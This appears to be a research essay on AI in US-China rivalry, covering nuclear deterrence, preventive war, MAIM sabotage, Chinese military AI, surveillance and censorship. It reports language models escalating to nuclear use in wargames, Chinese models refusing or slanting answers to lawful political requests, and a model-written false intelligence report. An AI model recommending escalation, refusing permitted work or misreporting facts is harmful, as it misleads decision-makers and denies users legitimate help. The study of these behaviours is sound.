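In 2024 Rivera and colleagues tested what language models would advise by having eight copies of a model lead eight invented countries for 14 turns, with options ranging from talks to nuclear strikes. They ran the test with five different models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that every model escalated at first. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions were rare. Developers have long since replaced all five models.

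*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. Two nuclear powers, loosely based on Cold War rivals, chose their moves at the same time, and each could announce one move and make another. Three models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. The table shows how often each model crossed a nuclear threshold, as a percentage of its appearances.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
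|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 | 64 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 | 29 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 36 | 14 |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 never chose it but reached it twice, both times because of a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's move with a more violent one. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. No model made a concession, even when it was losing, and opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves.

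The percentages come from only 14 appearances per model, so one game can change a figure by about seven percentage points. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Every game produced a winner, which may have encouraged the models to treat nuclear weapons as a way to win.

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, found much less nuclear use with a simpler test. They gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. Payne's models had many chances to escalate, which explains part of the difference. With a 2 per cent chance per turn, a model would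 use nuclear weapons in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games. That is still far below Payne's rates, so the design of his game must also have affected the result.

The results did not divide by country of origin. Zhipu's GLM and DeepSeek's model threatened nuclear force most often, but Baidu's ERNIE chose nuclear options least often of all eight. The answers were also unstable. All five runs of the same crisis question agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and 25 per cent of the time for DeepSeek. Some models recommend a nuclear strike much less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English, according to Jensen and colleagues' summary of an experiment by Touchent. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test of this kind, which gave nine models the same crisis and varied only the language.

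Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison and did not let the models ask for information or consult allies, so their test cannot show whether models are more aggressive than officials. It does give a reason for caution, because a commander who asked a model the same question twice could get opposite advice.

### Replies to Fearon

Rendall and colleagues reply that even if Fearon's technical analysis is right, an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. In the same RAND volume, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, and such beliefs could also lead to preventive attack. Fearon largely accepts this point. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but sees some risk from mutual fear in an intense crisis. He recommends making second-strike forces more robust, which helps only if rivals can see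 that they are robust.

New missile submarines take years to build, but rapid AI progress could produce better software for detecting them in months. The attacker would usually need new sensors and missiles too, which would also take time. The worrying exception is when it already has the sensors, because a software update might make them much more useful before the other side could respond.

*An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an article from the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, grants that superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" able to disable enemy command systems. Nobody can rule this out, and Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could control leaders' minds. But he objects that if analysts may imagine any power for AI, no policy could protect against it and no government could be trusted with it.

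The Institute for Law & AI draws a similar conclusion. It argues that the winner of the AI race will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives, and that international security is in grave danger whoever wins if AI undermines deterrence. On this view, Party control matters less than whether AI can disarm a nuclear power. The institute gives too little weight to how different governments might use such an ability, but it is right that Beijing would have reason to fear an American monopoly.

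### What the Chinese army has bought, tested and fielded

China's military, the PLA, expects war to become "intelligentized". Its writers describe warfare moving from mechanised, based on engines and armour, to informatised, based on networks, and then to a stage in which AI helps with sensing, decision-making and the control of unmanned weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. The Pentagon has described a Chinese concept called multi-domain precision warfare, which would use big data and AI to find weak points in an enemy's network of forces and strike them.

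The PLA has a particular reason to want decision aids. China has not fought a major war since 1979, and Party leaders have complained that some officers cannot judge a situation or make operational decisions. This inexperience also leaves it with little combat data for training or testing AI.

Much of the public evidence shows what the PLA wants, and less of it shows what troops use.

| Kind of evidence | Example | What it establishes |
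|---|---|---|
| Purchase notices | Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen | PLA units wanted these models |
| Research | Xi'an Technological University reported that a DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds | A laboratory system ran, but its advice may have been poor |
| Prototypes | The state arms maker Norinco unveiled a DeepSeek-powered support vehicle in February 2025 | A company built a vehicle, but troops may not use it |
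| Use in service | A PLA hospital adopted a DeepSeek model in 2025 to suggest treatments to doctors | The PLA used a commercial model outside combat |

In 2020 a Chinese state company released film of a truck that could launch a swarm of 48 small attack drones. The Jiutian, a large drone designed to release smaller ones in the air, made its first flight in December 2025. Neither demonstration shows that a swarm could keep working while an enemy jammed its signals. In 2024 researchers at a PLA college described an "AI commander" that could run simulated battles by itself, but confined it to the laboratory.

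Secret programmes may be further ahead, so the lack of public evidence does not prove that the PLA lacks combat AI. However, a published tender that mentions DeepSeek does not mean that DeepSeek helps to command Chinese forces, let alone that it has any role in nuclear weapons.

### Taiwan and conventional war

Nuclear weapons give Taiwan less protection than they give the United States, because Taiwan has none and American leaders would have to risk nuclear war on its behalf. A Chinese lead in AI could therefore matter there even if Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence. He accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack, and says those forces are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. They could protect themselves much as nuclear forces do, by moving, hiding and spreading out.

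Fearon guesses that AI would favour defenders once both sides had it. An army taking territory has to cross open ground or water, where accurate weapons can hit it, and a force invading Taiwan would have to cross a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. AI-aided hacking might also discourage an attack if each side feared that the other had broken into its systems. An attacker would not have this fear if it could disable the enemy's networks and be sure its own were secure, but Fearon does not know whether that is realistic.

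## Fear of a shift in power as a cause of war

A war over AI could start before either country has a decisive lead, if one government expects its rival to become much stronger soon and concludes that it will never have a better chance to stop that rival. An attack made for this reason starts a preventive war. The historian A.J.P. Taylor argued that every war between Europe's great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

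### The commitment problem

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should both prefer a deal that reflects the likely result. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon, gives two main reasons why governments sometimes fight anyway. Governments hide or exaggerate their strength, so they may disagree about who would win. They may also be unable to promise credibly that they will keep a deal, which is called a commitment problem.

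A rising state may sincerely promise not to exploit its future strength. But no world police force can enforce the promise, and once the state is stronger it can get better terms by threatening war. Its rival foresees this and may prefer to fight while its own chances are still good. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have liked to promise not to press Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but once stronger it could have broken that promise, and Austria-Hungary would have had to give way. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

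A state that is falling behind a rival may go to war because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later. This can happen without hatred, misunderstanding or any expectation of invasion. Washington, for example, could fear a Chinese lead in AI because it expects that Beijing could then dictate terms over Taiwan or trade, even if it does not believe that China would ever attack the United States.

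Secrecy makes a deal even harder to reach. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were confident of beating Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his own side an even chance. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake without revealing how it planned to win. A government with a secret AI-built cyberweapon would have the same problem, because proving the weapon works would let the rival fix the flaw it exploits. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's reasons to the approach of superintelligence and concludes that the commitment problem is more dangerous.

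### A worked example

A small model, adapted from Fearon and from Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), represents a declining state's choice between fighting now and waiting. Each year, two states divide a prize worth 1. Both value next year's prize at d = 0.9 of this year's, so receiving the whole prize every year forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The declining state would win a war now with probability p1 = 0.6. Once its rival's AI arrives next year, that probability falls to p2 = 0.2 and stays there. The winner of a war takes the whole prize permanently, and war costs each side c = 0.1 a year.

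For the declining state, war now is worth (p1 − c)/(1 − d) = (0.6 − 0.1)/0.1 = 5.0. For the rival it is worth (0.4 − 0.1)/0.1 = 3.0. Together they would get 8 out of a possible 10, so both would gain from a lasting deal that gave them, say, 6 and 4. But from next year the rival could get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 a year by fighting, and it would not honour a deal that gave it less. The most it can credibly promise to leave the declining state is therefore 0.3 a year, which is p2 + c. Even if it hands over the entire prize this year, the best possible peace is worth

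1 + d(p2 + c)/(1 − d) = 1 + 0.9 × 0.3/0.1 = 3.7

The declining state fights even though both sides know that a better outcome exists.

| Situation | War now | Best possible peace | Declining state's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.2 next year | 5.0 | 3.7 | War |
| Chance falls only to 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.5 | Peace |
| Chance falls to 0.2, but nuclear retaliation raises its own cost of war to 0.4 | 2.0 | 3.7 | Peace |
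| Chance falls to 0.2 in four equal yearly steps | 5.0 | 5.4 | Peace |

With the original costs, the declining state fights if it expects its chance of winning to fall below about 0.34 next year. If the fall is slower, the rival has several years to compensate the declining state, so Powell identifies large, rapid shifts in power as the common cause of such wars. The argument about AI and war therefore depends heavily on the speed of the shift, discussed earlier. If factories and training delay the military effects of better AI, the two governments have more time to bargain.

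Patience makes war more likely in this model. If the declining state valued next year only half as much as this year, war would be worth 1.0 to it and peace 1.3, so it would accept the generous offer now and live with the consequences.

The "best possible peace" also assumes a generous rival. In Fearon's version, the rising state demands everything it can get, leaving the declining state only what it could win by fighting. The declining state would then fight even if its chance of winning fell only to 0.4, because peace would be worth 3.7 rather than 5.5. Nuclear weapons would also be less reliable in preventing war. With a war cost of 0.4, the declining state could later gain nothing by fighting, so peace would be worth only the 1.0 it receives this year, while war would be worth 2.0. The cost would have to exceed 0.5 for war to be the worse choice no matter what the rising state later demanded.

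### What the numbers stand for

The prize is whatever the two countries dispute, such as Taiwan's future, sea lanes and trade rules. Nobody knows p1, the chance that force used today would stop the rival's AI programme and settle those disputes, because nobody has tried. The value of p2, the chance that force would succeed after the rival's AI arrives, is even less certain because it depends on whether AI can overcome nuclear deterrence and how fast armies could use it. Leaders' patience, d, also has to be guessed.

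The losses from war are the easiest factor to judge. In a full nuclear exchange, each country would surely suffer losses worth more than half of everything in dispute, and on that assumption the model predicts no deliberate all-out war. The model more readily allows for an attack that a government thinks it can keep limited, such as sabotaging a data centre, where the danger is that the government misjudges how the other side will respond.

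Fear of a shift in power does not always lead to war, even when the attacker's likely losses look bearable. In 1963 and 1964, American officials studied attacks on China's nuclear sites and sounded out Moscow about acting together. China could not then have retaliated with nuclear weapons, but President Johnson decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. However, China's arsenal grew slowly, and the model predicts less danger when power shifts slowly.

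Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that such a war would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over an activity that looks harmless. But they also cite the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles. They think a similar gamble would be most likely if one country's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

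### Either country could be the one that falls behind

Fear of a shift in power can lead to war whichever country is rising. The United States currently leads in both AI models and compute, so Beijing has more reason than Washington to fear the future. To Beijing, Anthropic's preferred scenario, in which the United States holds a long lead and then bargains from strength, looks like the kind of future peace that a declining state might fight to avoid. This mechanism supports the claim that a Chinese lead would endanger peace, but it applies equally to an American lead.

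Party control could still matter by making China's promises less credible. Fearon notes that elected leaders can make a threat or a promise believable because voters may punish them for breaking it. A leadership that is perfectly secure at home has to rely on its international reputation or on costly military steps. The United States has less of this advantage than it seems to. In 2018 it left the nuclear agreement with Iran while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, and President Trump's own voters did little to punish him.

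Powell's model of rival factions within a state suggests that a ruling group may choose a war that is bad for the country if victory would improve its own chance of staying in power. This is more likely when the group shares little with those outside it, and the Party shares very little. But losing a war could also end the Party's rule, so whether this makes war more likely depends on how confident its leaders are of winning.

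Taiwan makes the commitment problem worse because the disputed territory is itself a source of power. Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands in 1939, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more, and the refusal led to war. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so control of it could change who leads in AI. An invader might not get working factories, though, since they depend on foreign machines and on engineers who could leave. Powell shows that bargaining is most likely to fail when a single concession produces a sudden jump in power. Taiwan carries this risk because governments cannot easily divide it into smaller concessions, as they can with chip sales.

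### Calls to prepare for an attack

American analysts have begun to discuss preventive action openly. On 27 August 2026, CNAS published Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, on how human-level AI could affect competition with China. A week later, Stokes, a former Obama administration official, told an online event that the government should consider diplomatic, espionage, cyber and "kinetic" (physical attack) measures. He wanted agencies to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify them.

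Press coverage concentrated on the physical attacks. The full headline of Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, names Chinese data centres as the targets. That is harsher than a call to plan for several options, and Chinese officials who read it may see a reason to protect or hide their computers. The Malaysian writer Lim Teck Ghee blames American insecurity in Aliran's *Washington's AI insecurity is edging the world towards catastrophe* (2026). Malaysia has a direct interest because Chinese companies rent chips in data centres there, so an attack on China's compute could mean an attack on a third country.

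### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposes that states use the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which sells services to AI developers and the Pentagon. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, and knowing this should deter every state from trying.

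*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a threat that escalates in steps. A rival could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's computers or power supply, and as a last resort fire missiles at it. The paper also recommends that states agree on what would provoke each step, and that they build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

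MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because it stops a project in advance instead of punishing an attack afterwards. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to show why that matters. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D)/π

where I is the cost of acting, D the damage from retaliation, and π the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons first. With I = 1 and D = 100, a strike with an even chance of success needs a prize worth 102. At one chance in ten it needs 910, so a rival that can retaliate makes waiting safe. In a race to superintelligence, on the paper's assumptions, a country that waits gets nothing if its rival succeeds, and shares the ruin if the rival loses control of its AI. The result depends on the assumption that the winner dominates completely, which is far from certain.

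#### Seeing a rival's progress

The best-known critique, Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, objects that a government can see missiles coming but may not see an AI project, or may see the building without knowing how capable the model inside is. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers, centres on the same objection. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that most AI companies have such weak security that a capable state can find out what they are doing.

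Rival governments may be able to spy on and sabotage AI projects today, but that gives companies a reason to improve their security, as they should to keep out criminals. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a narrow target for security, which has to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model yet weak enough for rival governments to watch the project and damage it.

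False information may be more dangerous than missing information. According to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model in spring 2026 to write a report claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, but the military had quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. A boarding party can at least check such a claim by opening the ship's containers, but an intelligence agency that believes a rival has built a dangerous model has no equally simple way to check.

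#### Where the red line lies

Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", their name for full recursive self-improvement. Wildeford and Delaney reply that a country could approach it in small steps, none large enough to justify an attack. Claude's rapidly growing share of Anthropic's AI research shows what this might look like. A rival that waited for full autonomy might act too late, and one that drew the line at a 50 per cent share would be threatening war over a figure based on Claude's own grading.

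Hendrycks and Khoja think a vague line can still deter. American generals have suggested that a cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how severe the attack would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is imperfect because a blackout is sudden and obvious, whereas automation is gradual. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt superintelligence, warns that recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months or years, and that states could agree on earlier lines if inspectors had access to data centres.

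#### Whether sabotage would work

An attacker may only need to delay a country's AI development, so it does not have to destroy every data centre, whereas a nuclear first strike would have to destroy nearly every missile. But even delay can be hard. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, one of the cases considered earlier, destroying three quarters of a country's chips would only halve its research speed. A rival six months behind would then need a year to catch up, and the country might have replaced some of its machines by then.

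Wildeford and Delaney add that developers could spread training over many sites or put computers underground. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest data centres give off so much heat that they are hard to bury, and that an attacker could also block the supply of new chips. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is strongest for the huge centres that train frontier models today, and would weaken if better methods let a developer get the same result from scattered machines.

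Past sabotage has delayed the programmes it hit without ending them. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq turned to a larger secret effort that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. A RAND team led by Iskander Rehman also questions whether the threat of sabotage gives a country reason to stop voluntarily, since it would lose its programme either way. If sabotage works nine times in ten, a country that goes ahead still has a 10 per cent chance of success, while one that stops has none. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the country must also devote resources to protecting its project, which slows it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would warn everyone else.

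#### Escalation

The worst case is that a cyberattack leads to an attack on people. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear strategy left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China might therefore decide that sabotaging an American AI project was too dangerous, in which case its threat of sabotage would not deter the United States. Or it might go ahead and provoke a nuclear response.

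Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers deterrence to a race but warns that as developers get better at keeping out hackers and spies, the milder forms of sabotage stop working and only missiles remain. Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create, and that agreed steps would reduce those dangers. They are right that states would consider sabotage even if nobody had named the idea. But agreed steps require more trust than the two governments have shown, and without such steps, one side's plans could look to the other like preparations for war.

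Threats of retaliation could also protect AI projects. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and finds one, by Seth Baum and colleagues, that proposes retaliating against anyone who attacks vital AI infrastructure, so that rival AI powers can coexist. This might prevent a missile strike on a data centre, but it would not stop one country from pulling far ahead, so the original commitment problem would remain.

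### Making restraint believable

Fearon also mentions that a rising state can avoid war by giving up some of the sources of its new strength, which may harm it less than being attacked. European powers once did something similar when a country that gained territory let its rivals make compensating gains.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers ways a leading AI power could show restraint, including writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern a model's behaviour, building hardware that prevents certain capabilities, and limiting who in government may use the system. Some of these would be easy to undo. A government could order a developer to rewrite a model's rules overnight, and foreigners would probably not know. Hardware limits would last longer, but rivals would have to inspect the chips to believe the limits were real.

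Even a generous offer can fail if it leaves the leading country ahead. According to research that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, because it saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. China and the United States would be similarly suspicious of each other's promises to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

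## Repression, influence abroad and whose control is worse

The argument's fifth premise is that the Party would put powerful AI to worse use than other holders would. This rests partly on the claim that AI could let any government control people with help from fewer people, and partly on the Party's own record. The record matters because how a government treats the people it already has power over helps show whether to trust its promise to use superintelligence peacefully.

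### Ruling with fewer helpers

Dictators need many people to obey them. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, one for every 180 residents, and roughly twice as many informers. At the same ratio, China would need almost eight million full-time staff. They have to be paid, and they may refuse orders when the ruler needs them most. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, though other commanders obeyed. In Leipzig that October, thousands of armed police and soldiers stood by while about 70,000 people marched, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

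Language models can already do much of the work of surveillance. If a billion people each sent 50 messages a day of 30 tokens, a model would have to process 1.5 trillion tokens a day. At ten US cents per million tokens, a plausible price for a small model, that would cost about $150,000 a day. The state would also need access to the messages. Encryption can prevent that, but WeChat, China's main messaging app, is not end-to-end encrypted, so the company that runs it can read them.

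Cheap monitoring could also make a regime harder to unseat. People rarely join a protest unless they expect others to join, so police who can identify the organisers early may stop it before anyone sees how much support it has. But arresting people still takes officers. No government yet has machines that can replace police and soldiers on the street, so the automated repression that Anthropic warns of is still a future danger.

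### Xinjiang

The worst documented case is Xinjiang, the region in north-western China where most Uyghurs live. From about 2016, police there used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, software that combined data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and home visits and flagged people for investigation. According to a leaked official document, it flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and arrested another 706. Researchers estimate the camps held a million people or more. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity. Beijing says the camps were vocational training centres to counter terrorism and that all trainees had left by the end of 2019.

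*The party's AI* reports that early versions of the platform wrongly classified some people as high risk, and that police had orders to follow it without question (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025). The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) published the report with funding from the Human Rights Foundation.

Xinjiang still needed police alongside the platform. It advertised about 100,000 security jobs in the year from August 2016, many times its usual number, and the camps needed guards. The case is strong evidence of how the Party would use powerful surveillance against a group it distrusts, but weaker evidence that AI lets a ruler do without human enforcers.

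### Protest and facial recognition

Economists have tested whether surveillance AI works as a means of control in the rest of China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a government database of almost three million purchasing contracts. They identified local police contracts for facial recognition and compared prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces, quarter by quarter.

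When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a figure varies, police purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, when the economists used only unrest predicted from local weather. They used weather because a thunderstorm can keep people at home but has no direct connection with police budgets.

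It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced later unrest, because the police who expect the most trouble buy the most equipment. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how unrest in different prefectures changed with weather that usually goes with protest. The weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller where police had one standard deviation more facial recognition, and about half as large where they had also bought many high-resolution cameras. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no clear difference, and neither did cameras alone.

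The staffing results bear most directly on the fear of automated repression. Police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought facial recognition, and more of their recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Spending on repression at home also helped to pay for products that companies could sell abroad. Those that won a police contract after unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49 per cent, and became three times as likely to export.

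The evidence that facial recognition reduces protest is weaker than the evidence that police buy it after protests. The main estimate is barely statistically significant even by a lenient standard, though some versions of it are stronger. Weather alone predicted unrest poorly, so the economists had to combine it with data on protests elsewhere in China that day. News records also miss events that censors hide. The economists do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. In November 2022, after the period their data cover, crowds in several cities protested against Covid rules despite heavy camera surveillance. Police then used phone data and other surveillance to trace participants.

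### Language models in censorship, courts and prisons

AI already does the first round of censorship in China. Software from Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance scans posts, pictures and live video, removes clear violations and sends doubtful cases to human reviewers. The three companies also sell these systems to smaller firms, which are legally required to censor their own users. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that employers still wanted political judgement, because software misses satire, coded language and sudden changes in what the Party considers sensitive. In 2025 more than 3,000 staffing companies were recruiting and supplying censors.

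Commercial models also handle Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages poorly, since few customers would pay for better models. The state is funding models for these languages, with the stated purpose of monitoring what people say in them. If these models work, some minority groups will lose the little privacy their languages have given them.

Prosecutors in Shanghai use a system that recommends whether to prosecute and what sentence to seek. If it recommends prosecution, a prosecutor who wants to drop the case must explain why and send an approval form to a senior official. The system therefore acts as a check on prosecutors and makes leniency more work. Academics who had access to an earlier Shanghai system found that defendants learned its recommendation but not its data, methods or accuracy. Prisons in Fujian province say they use DeepSeek to profile inmates from their communications,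 family background and risk reports, and to predict how they will behave.

Many of these accounts come from officials and suppliers who want to look modern, so the systems may do less than claimed. Courts elsewhere use AI too, and Brazil's have built or adopted more than 140 programs. In China, AI speeds up a court system that acquitted only 418 people in 2024, and ASPI's researchers judge that it worsens existing dangers there more than it creates new ones.

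### What Chinese models refuse to do

Chinese models can carry political limits to users abroad. CAISI tested how often they repeat official narratives. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, tested what they refuse to help with. It gave four Chinese and four American models 216 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, such as a petition. Versions of the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, and differed only in the place names and the word for the government. The table shows the percentage of English-language requests that the models refused.

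| Request | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86 | 23 |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24 | 0 |
| Set in an invented place | 29 | Under 1 |
| Helps people to organise | 60 | 15 |
| Only expresses an opinion | 33 | Under 1 |

Moonshot's Kimi, for example, wrote a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused to do the same for Chinese cities, recommending official channels instead. The Chinese models even refused 54 per cent of requests to organise support for the government. Earlier research similarly found that Chinese censors often tolerate criticism but act against anything that could bring a crowd together.

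The models are less selective than those censors, since they also refused 42 per cent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. Liu and colleagues point out that this disadvantages rulers, who learn about corruption and policy failures from complaints. The experiment cannot show that Chinese regulation caused the refusals, and the American models were also more cautious about China. When requests were in Chinese, the gap in outright refusals between China and other places was much smaller, partly because the models more often gave evasive answers instead.

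*InfoOps Bench* (2026) found the same sensitivity in newer models. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of requests involving harmless political claims but only 18 per cent of those involving claims critical of China. Kimi K3's compliance rate was 64 percentage points lower for the critical claims. Ten of the 19 models tested showed a drop of less than 10 points, and Claude Opus 5 complied more often when the claims were critical of China.

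A slanted answer can be harder to notice than a refusal. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a shift from refusals to slanted answers in Chinese models that interpret pictures. In an example from Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), ASPI researchers showed an Alibaba model a photograph of a protest over abuses in Xinjiang, and the model described people "holding signs with incorrect statements".

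Whether such limits affect foreign companies that use a Chinese model depends on where the developer puts them. Moonshot's online service blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical requests in *InfoOps Bench* before the model could answer, but a foreign company that runs its own copy of Kimi avoids that filter. DeepSeek built other limits into the R1 model. Research reviewed in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that these limits persisted across languages and passed to models distilled from R1. But the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to remove the censorship, as Ding notes in ChinAI. A capable company can therefore avoid most of a Chinese model's political limits if it knows what to look for and thinks the work is worthwhile, but a small firm that wants a cheap customer-service tool probably won't do that work.

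### Covert influence

The Party also tries to influence foreigners through false accounts. In June 2025 OpenAI said it had banned ChatGPT accounts used by people probably based in China to write posts and replies about Taiwan and other subjects. They had also used ChatGPT to draft staff performance reviews for the operation. Few real people engaged with the posts. That August, researchers at Vanderbilt University said that documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, showed that the company had collected data on at least 117 members of the US Congress and was developing AI-driven propaganda. GoLaxy denied running a network of false accounts.

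These cases are good evidence of intent, but they do not show that China leading in AI would make much difference. The operators in OpenAI's case used an American model, and they struggled to find an audience. Better models might help them by holding long, personal conversations with individuals, which are harder for outsiders to detect than a flood of similar posts.

### Who buys surveillance AI

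Chinese companies also sell surveillance systems to other governments. A witness from CNAS (2023) told Congress that at least 80 countries had adopted Chinese police and surveillance technology, and argued that Chinese-style rules were spreading with it. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) compares China with other sellers, using 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021 collected from company announcements and news reports. The average number of deals per buying country, among the 100 largest economies, was as follows.

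| Seller | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies bought more than twice as many surveillance AI systems as other countries, partly because they are richer. But after accounting for its other high-technology exports, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a strong democracy. American exports showed no such pattern.

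Weak democracies and autocracies appear to buy surveillance AI from China in response to unrest. In years when unrest was one standard deviation higher, they were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy it, though the lower estimate is hard to distinguish from chance. Their purchases from the United States did not rise, and strong democracies did not buy more from China after unrest. The data count deals but don't show how governments used the products, which included security equipment for a bridge. American companies might be reluctant to announce sales to dictators, but the results were similar when the economists excluded the United States.

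### Whether the politics travels with the product

Yoo and Mueller's 2023 article *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda?* cautions against assuming that Chinese technical standards are meant to spread digital repression. It concerns the internet, including New IP, a new core protocol proposed by Huawei that many critics saw as friendly to authoritarian rule. In a passage that Ding quotes, Yoo and Mueller compare the fear of such standards to the old American hope that the internet would bring democracy everywhere. The internet did not liberate China, Russia or Iran, so they see no reason why a network designed around state control should make other countries authoritarian.

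Ding worries about surveillance, but thinks it is a large step from China keeping pace in AI to repression becoming entrenched around the world. He also doubts that countries will choose between a complete American system and a complete Chinese one. Perplexity, for instance, lets subscribers use a Chinese model, Kimi, alongside American ones.

Yoo and Mueller make an exception for governments that have already embraced authoritarianism, and the trade data suggest that this exception matters. Weak democracies and autocracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest had larger declines in election quality between the mid-2000s and about 2020. Strong democracies that bought it showed no clear decline. Beraja and colleagues think a government that wants more control may both buy cameras and weaken elections, so they do not claim that the purchases caused the declines.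 Election quality also declined in weak democracies and autocracies after they bought American systems during unrest, although that estimate is less certain.

Countries that imported more were also less likely to become consolidated democracies. Of the 21 weak democracies and autocracies that imported more than the typical amount during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. The numbers are too small to prove much. If imports made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in nine.

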